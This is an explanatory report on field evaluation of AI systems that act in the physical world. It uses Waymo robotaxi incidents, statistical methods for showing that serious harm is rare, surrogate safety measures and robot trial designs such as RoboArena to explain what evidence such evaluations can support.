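# Field evaluation of AI systems in physical settings: what to measure and what the evidence can support

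## What a field evaluation measures

Field evaluation means measuring how an AI system performs in the real place, with the real people and equipment, where it operates or will operate. This report covers systems that act on the physical world or on people in it, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots in hospitals, software that runs a shop, and scanners that screen visitors at a gate. Developers test the underlying AI model long before a field evaluation, usually on a computer. Those tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cover only the model, which is just one of the parts that affect whether somebody gets hurt.

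A robotaxi has many such parts. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. Driverless means that no human driver is in the vehicle, though passengers may be. Each car carries sensors and a model that turns their signals into steering and braking. It also depends on Waymo staff elsewhere who give remote assistance, meaning they provide information or advice while the car controls its own movement. In remote operation, by contrast, a distant person moves the machine directly. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents can move one of the company's cars remotely, and only when it has stopped. In February 2026 Waymo said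 it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars.

The capacity of that staff became a safety matter on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a power substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes requests a confirmation before the car proceeds. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of an intersection and other drivers had to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also took down cellular networks, which raises the question of what a car does when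 it cannot reach its remote staff.

In IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Repeated tests of one car at one dark signal would have recorded thousands of successes but missed the queue of cars needing help.

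Software updates matter too. Waymo set up its confirmation procedure when the fleet was small, and after the outage it began sending every car an update with information about regional power cuts. Updates do not always work. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

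Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 after 13 incidents in freeway construction zones (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). That November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active closure on Highway 101 despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

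### Capability evidence and deployment evidence

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Takeshi Ando of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore distinguishes capability evidence from deployment evidence. The first shows that a system can do a task under specified conditions, while the second shows that people can install, secure, update and maintain it at a particular site, and recover it after a failure. Ando argues that an evaluation should therefore cover the whole arrangement: the robot policy (the learned program that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements), the robot's body, the site, the surrounding work routines, the safety equipment and the people responsible for it.

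The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A hospital delivery robot may navigate a corridor perfectly and still fail because the elevators are full or the staff have changed their routine. A warehouse robot may never hit anything and still leave jobs unfinished because another computer system doesn't respond in time. Ando also warns of hidden labour. A team can report few collisions while a trained engineer repeatedly restarts the robot, and that engineer may not be available at the next site.

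Ando would first require a system to reach a minimum on each critical dimension, including safety, security and the handling of updates, rather than average all this into one score. A high rate of task success could not make up for missing one of these minimums. This seems right for machines that can injure people, but it remains a proposal. Ando sets no universal thresholds, and nobody has yet shown on a large scale that a good profile predicts fewer failures. An evaluator could test this by recording each system's profile at the start of a pilot, counting the later interventions per hour of operation, and checking whether systems with better profiles had fewer.

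### From model tests to unsupervised use

Model tests run the software on stored inputs and score the output. A vision model may label every traffic light in a set of photographs correctly, but no car moves, and a mistake in one photograph has no effect on the next. In a simulation, the simulated car's movements change what its cameras see. However, a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. For example, a simulator of one car and its surroundings leaves out remote staff, so it can't reproduce a backlog of requests for their help.

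Staged trials test the real machine with real objects under conditions that the experimenters arrange, such as a closed course with a dummy pedestrian. The physics is real, but the system faces only the surprises that the experimenters planned. Supervised pilots run the system in its real setting with a person ready to take over. This protects the public, but when the safety driver brakes, nobody learns what the car would have done. The record therefore shows how well the car and the driver performed together.

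Only unsupervised use shows how the system performs without a human backup. But nobody controls the test conditions or sits in the car to note near misses, and the public bears the risk while the evidence comes in. After questioning seven US operators, Senator Markey's office concluded that a driverless car needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than a car with a human backup behind the wheel.

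Companies usually work through these settings in order, and California's permits follow a similar sequence. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without one. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. A failure rate calculated over the full 9 million miles mixes two different measurements.

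No amount of testing before release makes the later stages unnecessary. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give three reasons: conditions drift, people change their behaviour in response to the system, and many failures start in the data pipelines and connections around the model. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that tests on a computer show a system's immediate outputs, but its longer-term consequences appear only when people use it in context.

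### What to record

The table lists what a field evaluation should record, with a robotaxi as the example.

| Quantity | Meaning | For a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of attempts that reach the stated goal | Rides that end at the requested address |
| Harm by severity | Injuries, deaths and damage, in separate grades | A scraped bumper and a broken leg, counted apart |
| Near misses | Events that came close to harm | Hard braking; a cyclist who has to swerve |
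| Interventions | Any moment when a person takes over, resets, repairs or corrects the system during operation | A correction from remote staff; a tow |
| Recovery after failure | Whether, how fast and with whose help the system returns to safe operation | Minutes that a stalled car blocks an intersection |
| Effects on bystanders and workers | Costs to people who did not choose to use the system | Delayed ambulances; overloaded remote staff |
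| Exposure | The amount of operation in which a harmful event could have occurred | Miles, rides, dark signals crossed |
| Operating domain | The stated conditions in which the developer intends the system to work | City streets in dry weather, no freeways |
| Software version | The release that was running at the time of each event | Before or after the school-bus update |

Interventions are among the most informative of these but are rarely reported. In a February 2026 letter to Waymo, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that companies had provided little information about how often remote staff must step in. The count also depends on what qualifies as an intervention. A remote agent who tells a car to take another route has corrected it, but one who only confirms that a dark intersection is clear perhaps has not. Yet on December 20, the confirmations stopped traffic. Evaluators need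 to decide how to classify such cases before they start counting, and it is safest to report corrections and confirmations separately.

The measure of exposure has to fit the event being studied. Miles are a sensible denominator for collisions, and Waymo's cars drove over four million of them a week in early 2026. For a city-wide blackout, the relevant measure is the number of blackouts the fleet has been through, and the company says the earlier ones were smaller.

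The operating domain, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain", differs from city to city and changes from month to month. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas before the November 2026 pause. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in several cities that May, a day after suspending all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded roads. The label "Waymo, 2026" therefore covers several domains, and an evaluator needs to record the dates for each domain and each software version.

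### The evaluation contract

Even a complete record can mislead if someone uses it to answer the wrong question. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues argue that this happens regularly when people treat data from monitoring or regulatory reporting as a fair comparison between systems. They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. The evaluator starts with the claim or decision, then looks for evidence that fits it. The outcome, exposure, operating domain, comparator and method of data capture must all match the claim. The comparator is whatever the system is measured against, such as human drivers on the same streets, an earlier version or the procedure it replaces.

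Lin and colleagues give disengagements as an example of an outcome mismatch. These are the moments in road tests when the automated system switches off or the test driver takes over. California collected these figures for years, but using them to rank companies can mislead, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements and may be safer as a result. The California DMV describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons across companies.

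NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, but it does not relate those crashes to miles driven, so the reports lack a measure of exposure. Suppose that in one week a large fleet drives four million miles and reports eight crashes, while a small fleet drives 200,000 miles and reports two. The small fleet has a quarter as many crashes but five times the crash rate, at ten per million miles compared with two.

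A domain mismatch arises when a claim covers driving conditions that the evidence does not. Years of good results on city streets do not show that a system can handle a closed freeway lane at night, as Waymo's recalls suggest. Even when a claim stays within its domain, the comparison group can be inappropriate. If an analyst compares robotaxis in a few warm cities with the average driver nationwide, part of any difference comes from snow and rural highways. A later section covers the studies that compare crash rates with those of human drivers and how they choose their benchmarks.

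Crash counts depend on how much data a company captures, so the company that monitors its cars most carefully can appear to have the worst record. If its cars transmit sensor data after every bump, it learns of crashes that a rival hears about only when someone complains. NHTSA's crash reports have this weakness, and they also contain unverified details and multiple reports of the same crash.

Lin and colleagues add that matching cannot remove the operator's interest in the result. The operator has the mileage, the logs and the context of each failure, and may also define the event categories and choose the baseline. Excluding operators would make most serious evaluation impossible, so Lin and colleagues ask them to disclose their definitions and methods. They also ask for outside audits, controlled access to data and, where feasible, independent replication. Finally, they ask developers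 to plan the measurements before deployment, because nobody can recover exposure data that a system never logged.

The contract is only a checklist for reasoning, and the paper presents it that way. The paper builds it on one case, automated driving, and doesn't estimate safety rates. The contract also doesn't determine how much data is enough, so a claim can match its evidence on every point and still rest on too few miles.

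### What regulators, developers and site owners need

To decide whether to permit, restrict or stop a system, a regulator needs rates of harm within a stated domain, in a form that fits the restrictions it can impose. California's 2026 rules, for example, require companies to report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, and allow the DMV to set deployment limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Regulators also have to consider events that no fleet has yet experienced. After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. Fleet records cannot provide that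 proof, so it would have to come from drills and simulation.

Developers want to know what to fix and whether a new version is fit to release. One well-documented event may be enough to show what to fix, while a crash rate helps little with that. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo recalled the software and finished the update on November 6, 2026. Developers need rates to decide whether to release a version, because an update that fixes one fault can cause another elsewhere.

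The owner of a site, such as a hospital manager or a shopkeeper, wants to know whether the system works there. A good average across fifty hospitals is weak evidence that it will work in one with a single slow elevator. A trial on the premises that measures the staff's time as well as the robot's deliveries is more useful. For the same reason, Ando lists the move to a new site as a separate test phase.

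### Proposals for a science of evaluation

Several groups have argued that AI needs a science of evaluation tied to real use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, drawing three lessons from medicine, aviation and car safety: measure what matters in real use, keep refining the measures, and build institutions to do the work. Their examples fit physical systems well. After COVID-19 vaccines were released, reports of side effects revealed a heart inflammation, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for boys and young men, the group most at risk. European car safety rules once focused on the people inside the car and later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to work the same way, with findings after release used to improve the tests done before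 it. They cite a count from the end of 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

The paper gives little practical guidance. It covers systems that generate text and images, and it offers no procedure for deciding how long a pilot should last or which failures should end it. Two related programmes go further into method. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes one of them, FRAME, a forum at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have thousands of remote participants work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did with the results, including when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios, and the difference between the two shows what people add. The design suits office software, but remote volunteers doing substitute tasks cannot replace testing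 at a loading dock or on a crowded street.

CIRCLE (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) transfers more easily because it is a sequence of steps. Evaluators ask people at a site what worries them, turn each worry into something observable, run trials, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and keep monitoring. In the worked example, a school fears that teachers will rely too heavily on a chatbot, so the evaluators track how often teachers check the quizzes it writes. For a delivery robot, evaluators might interview nurses and porters and measure how often they have to clear its path. The process requires time, specialist staff and formal protection for participants, and Schwartz, Westling and colleagues concede that many teams could not sustain it alone.

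## How much operation it takes to show that serious harm is rare

Deaths and serious injuries are rare per mile or per hour, so even a dangerous system can run for a long time without causing one. If a few assumptions hold, a simple calculation gives the number of miles or hours a system must run without causing serious harm to rule out a given rate of it.

### The zero-event rule

Suppose a system causes some kind of harm at a rate R per mile. The chance that it causes no harm in a given mile is 1 − R. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the chance of n harmless miles is (1 − R)^n, which for small R is very close to e^(−Rn). An evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below R chooses n so that n harmless miles would be unlikely if the rate were R or higher. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, then e^(−Rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives Rn = 3.0, so n = 3/R.

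The evaluator then has 95% confidence that the rate is below R, meaning that a system with a rate of R or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below R, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the same formula sets the length of a road test in ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving functions that may be unsafe even when nothing has broken. The car fails if a single hazardous event occurs during the test, so even systems that are safer than required often fail. One that causes harm at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that is ten times safer than required still fails about a quarter of the time.

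### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of the rule is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2016. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance that must be driven without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Less severe events happen more often, so the required distances are shorter, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

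Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have since grown much larger. At the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars covered in early 2026, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But a company can only collect miles that fast once it has thousands of driverless cars on public roads, so it still cannot prove they are safe until after release.

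The benchmark fatality rate also changes. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, close to RAND's figure, but NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the required distance rises to about 303 million miles.

These distances assume that nobody dies. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so its developer would have to compare the number of deaths with the number that human drivers would have caused. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. But the fleet's count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, and a 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 11 deaths. The expected gap is only just that large, so the fleet would have a 50%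 chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at Waymo's early-2026 pace.

The difference in deaths between the fleet and human drivers grows in proportion to the distance driven, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that distance. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the distance needed to show it. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate that distance as 215 billion miles. Large improvements are far easier to show. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate has about a three in four chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death, which is enough to show that its death rate is lower.

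These calculations treat the human rate as exactly known, but Kalra and Paddock point out that it is an estimate from a single year and that official figures miss perhaps a quarter of injuries. Accounting for this uncertainty would require even more miles.

### When harm does occur

The same reasoning applies to records with a few harmful events. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count of rare, independent events. The evaluator uses it to find the expected number of events that would produce the observed count or fewer only 5% of the time. Dividing this upper limit by the exposure gives the highest rate compatible with the record.

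| Events observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Robot hours to show fewer than one injury per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 600,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 950,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 1.26 million |

One death therefore adds about 160 million miles to the driving a developer needs. But the developer has to choose the test in advance. If it plans for 275 million miles without a death, has one death, and then extends the test to 435 million miles, it gets a second chance to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass one test or the other nearly 8% of the time, instead of 5%.

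The last column applies to a warehouse with 50 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, for example, or 200,000 robot-hours in total. US employers report injuries per 200,000 worker-hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Suppose the manual process that the robots replace injured one person per 200,000 hours. After a year without injuries, the upper limit for the robots is three per 200,000 hours, so they could still be nearly three times as dangerous. Showing that they are safer takes three years without an injury, or almost five years with one. For a type of injury a hundred times rarer, such as a disabling one, it would take 300 years without an injury of that type. Even then, robot-hours and worker-hours measure different things, because one robot may run beside ten people and another beside none.

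Employers often overlook how little they can learn from such counts. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) calculated that a company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. (The upper limit is above the 4.7 in the table because this interval is two-sided.) If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its recorded rate doubles, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

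### What breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes one fixed rate of harm, but software updates can change that rate. On a strict reading, the count starts again with every release. A fleet that drives four million miles a week and gets a new version every four weeks collects 16 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, those miles rule out only death rates above about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible defence for combining miles across versions. The overall rate may stay roughly constant if a simple backup system that doesn't change between versions prevents most of the harm. A developer would have to show that this is true of its own cars.

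The kind of driving matters as well. A new city has different junctions, weather and road users, and even within one city a test can favour easy roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore applies the formula only if the routes cover the relevant hazards.

Independence is perhaps the weakest assumption for AI systems. Thousands of cars running the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, but its deaths come ten at a time, whenever a rare condition triggers a shared flaw. These episodes would occur about once in 920 million miles. The fleet would then have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% if deaths occurred independently, and ruling out this rate would take ten times the distance.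 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related result in software testing, where consecutive failures call for more additional testing than the same number of scattered ones.

Finally, the rule works only if every harmful event is counted. If an operator's records include only half of these events, the required exposure doubles. Records are unlikely to miss half of all deaths, but they could quite plausibly miss half of the bruises in a shop. Changes in reporting rules cause a similar problem. California has moved from disengagement reports to broader reporting requirements, so figures from before and after the change do not measure the same thing, as Lin and colleagues note.

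Logs can also record an event but omit what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and intervenes if one looks unsafe. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Adding the missing detail later takes work because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

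### Whether minor events predict serious ones

Hard braking, near-crashes and minor injuries happen far more often than deaths, so an evaluator can measure their rates quickly. These rates help show how rare serious harm is only if they rise and fall with it.

Some of the best evidence in favour comes from *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), which compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many stretches had hard braking as had crashes. Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 70 times the average hard braking for California freeways, and over 80 crashes in ten years.

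Hard braking can therefore help find dangerous places, but its frequency can't be converted into a crash rate. The coefficient that links the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. On freeways and similar roads, drivers in both states braked hard about 0.003 times per mile, yet California had 5.07 crashes per million miles and Virginia had 2.11. Li and colleagues also compared roads, not drivers or automated systems. If a developer tuned its software to brake more gently, the count would fall whether or not the car had become safer. The study also combines all police-reported crashes, so it doesn't show whether hard braking predicts the fatal ones.

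Results are mixed on whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. They come mostly from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in people's cars and record ordinary trips. A Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, finds that near-crashes of high and moderate severity are a valid substitute. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) used the statistics of extreme events to check whether the near-crashes in one large study resembled its crashes, and found a severe discrepancy for cars that ran into the vehicle ahead. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that when researchers mix many kinds of minor event, nobody knows whether the mixture represents serious crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes such measures as reliable for ranking situations by severity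 but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

Workplace data give more reason to doubt the common belief that preventing cuts and sprains prevents deaths. Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of records from construction companies and found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, they wrote that this "debunks the notion" that cutting the injury rate reduces the risk of high-impact events. They reported over 3 trillion worker-hours of data, which is hard to believe because it would amount to some 88 million people working full time for all 17 years. The study could also have missed a weak link, because both counts vary so much by chance.

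Minor events are probably useful evidence about serious ones where both have the same causes. Li and colleagues cite an earlier rule for near-crashes that requires both a similar causal mechanism and a strong correlation in frequency. Close passes of cyclists at right turns may well predict injuries to cyclists, but scraped bumpers in parking lots are very weak evidence of whether a car will drive into a closed freeway lane at night. The number of times a test driver takes over is also a weak proxy. Zhao and colleagues consider its trend useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

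### Starting from earlier evidence

A developer usually knows something about a system before road tests begin, and Bayesian methods include this knowledge in the calculation. The assessor assigns starting probabilities to different rates of harm and updates them as miles accumulate. Because there are so few harmful events, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and optimistic assumptions in them can go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a conservative version, in which the assessor states only a limited belief and the calculation uses the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with it.

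In the paper's main example, the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is all on a death rate just above the human one. The odds in favour of the safer rate are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the safer car is almost certain to do so, so a record of 69 million miles without a death raises the odds to 19 to 1. The strong starting belief therefore cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the requirement rises to 476 million.

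Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% starting belief on simulation, the record of similar systems, and formal checks of a simple backup that can stop the car. Even with that evidence, such confidence in a hundredfold advantage would be hard to defend for a car that relies on machine learning. A single death also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. To show a rate below 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the ordinary Poisson limit requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with the 90% starting belief requires 3.88 billion. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim better than the hundredfold target, because the assessor stated no belief about anything beyond it.

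### Moving to a new version or a new city

Zhao and colleagues apply the same approach to updates and new cities. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. In the least favourable case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just bad enough to fail. More death-free miles by the old version don't help, because they are what one would expect in that case. The assessor also starts with no belief about the new version other than that it is no worse than the old one.

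Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a milder change, in which the same car in the same city moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the thousand winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving after that adds very little. The calculation leaves out software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to add.

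Insurers have a similar problem when they price liability coverage for robotaxis in a city where none have driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) starts from credibility theory, the insurers' traditional method of combining a small local record with a larger pool. It uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. Austin has only 7 million of those miles, so its own rate of 10.2 crashes per million miles gets a weight of 0.12 and the overall rate of 5.6 gets 0.88, which gives an estimate of 6.1. Phoenix has the most miles, and its own rate gets a weight of 0.46.

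Jang then refines the model in two ways. It treats each software release as a possible change in risk, and it relies more on data from cities with similar roads, population and crash history. Boston's estimate, for example, draws mainly on data from San Francisco. There isn't yet enough data to support either refinement. About 99% of the crash records have the same version label, so the public data can't show how individual updates affected risk. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than simpler methods. A simulation suggested that a fair test would need about twelve cities.

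The forecasts for new cities are very uncertain. For Miami, the 95% range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. The forecasts also look too low. The middle estimates for Miami, Denver and Boston are between 0.7 and 1.2, while the lowest actual rate in the four cities with data is 2.9. The likely reason is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, and the dominant release multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the Boston estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's actual rate. An insurer who used the published figures would probably charge far too little. Even a corrected model would forecast only how often the cars crash, because Jang leaves severity to future work.

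## Controlled trials of robots on real hardware

Each time a robot arm tries to put a cup on a saucer, it succeeds or fails, so task success is much quicker to measure than deaths or serious injuries. In robotics, a trial is one attempt by a system at one task from one starting condition (many papers say "rollout" or "episode"). Roboticists mostly use trials to compare how well two or more robot policies perform, usually in a laboratory with a person standing by.

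### Why robot results are hard to reproduce

The same robot policy can succeed one day and fail the next because test conditions vary. Shifting sunlight changes the camera images, and a cup placed a few centimetres further away may be outside the range covered by the training data. Gripper pads wear down, cameras get knocked out of position, and two arms from the same factory differ slightly. If a team tests its old policy one day and its new one the next, any of these factors can produce a difference in the results.

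The people running the trials also affect the results. They set out the objects, decide when to end a struggling robot's attempt, and judge whether a cup hanging over the edge of the saucer counts as a success. A researcher who hopes the new policy will perform better may unintentionally give it slightly easier starting conditions.

Robot evaluations can reduce bias by borrowing blinding and random ordering from medical trials. In a blind trial, the evaluator doesn't know which policy is controlling the robot, so their hopes can't influence the setup or the score. Random order stops one policy from always getting the morning light or the fresh gripper pads. It also helps to run every policy from the same starting scene before moving on to the next, so that they all face the same hard scenes. Blinding is imperfect because an evaluator who has watched a policy many times may recognise how it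 moves.

These precautions make a comparison fair within one study, but results from laboratories that define success differently still aren't comparable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. In one paper, a grasp is successful if the robot holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while in another, half a second in simulation is enough. Of the 89 papers that report experiments on real robots, 19 don't give the number of trials.

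### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators choose the tasks and scenes, which most robot benchmarks fix to try to make results reproducible. Evaluators at seven universities tested generalist policies, which follow written instructions in places that weren't in their training data. They all used the same kind of robot, an arm on a movable table, with a two-finger gripper and several cameras.

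A comparison starts when an evaluator requests two policies from a central server. The server picks them at random and sends only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator then arranges a scene and types an instruction, such as to put yellow ducks in a mug. One policy attempts the task until it finishes or runs out of time. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the other policy attempts the same task. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks a favourite and explains the choice in writing. The next comparison can use a different task in a different room, because conditions only have to match within a pair.

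The preference adds information that the score lacks. The two disagreed in 11% of comparisons, often because both policies got the same score but one worked faster or fumbled less. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one got sidetracked by some plastic food.

To turn preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the system for rating chess players. It gives each policy an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

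P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two policies with equal abilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the stronger policy a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. A computer then finds the abilities that make the observed preferences most likely. Two policies that were never compared directly can still be ranked by their results against common opponents.

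This model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but conditions differ when evaluators pick their own tasks. A task so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add categories of task difficulty. In their version, policy A wins if it solves the task and policy B does not. In category t, the chance that A solves the task is σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t), where τ_t is the difficulty of the category and ψ_A,t adjusts for A being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. To get the chance that A wins, the model multiplies this by the chance that B fails and averages the result over the categories, weighted by how common each one is.

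Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and neither has any adjustment. In a category with difficulty 0.5, A succeeds and B fails in 39% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 14%. In a very easy category with difficulty −3, those figures fall to 5% and 2%, and nearly all comparisons are ties.

The fitting procedure infers the categories without human labels. It alternates between estimating which category each comparison belongs to and updating the abilities and difficulties to match. By default it uses 60 categories, so with seven policies it has more than 500 parameters to fit to 612 comparisons. It relies on penalties that keep the abilities and adjustments close to zero.

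The 612 comparisons covered all seven generalist policies publicly available for this robot. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, for 4,284 trials in total, and Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this exhaustive ranking than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 44 trials per policy on 17 fixed tasks. The version that included task difficulty matched the exhaustive ranking better than plain Bradley-Terry did, and about 100 comparisons were enough to come close to it.

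This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because its ranking and the exhaustive one come from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators and share some trials, whereas the conventional evaluation was judged against results on tasks it did not include. But 17 tasks in a few rooms are a poor sample for a policy that is supposed to work anywhere.

A more serious problem is that a Bradley-Terry model produces a complete ranking however little evidence there is. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out that the model does not limit the chance that this ranking is wrong. They reanalysed 5,106 trials of the same seven policies with a method that keeps the chance of any error in the ranking below 10%. The method could not separate five policies whose average progress was between 40% and 46%. It could only rank all five above a sixth, and the sixth above the seventh. The RoboArena model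 that includes task difficulty ranked all seven, but it put a different policy first after 2,450 trials than after 5,106.

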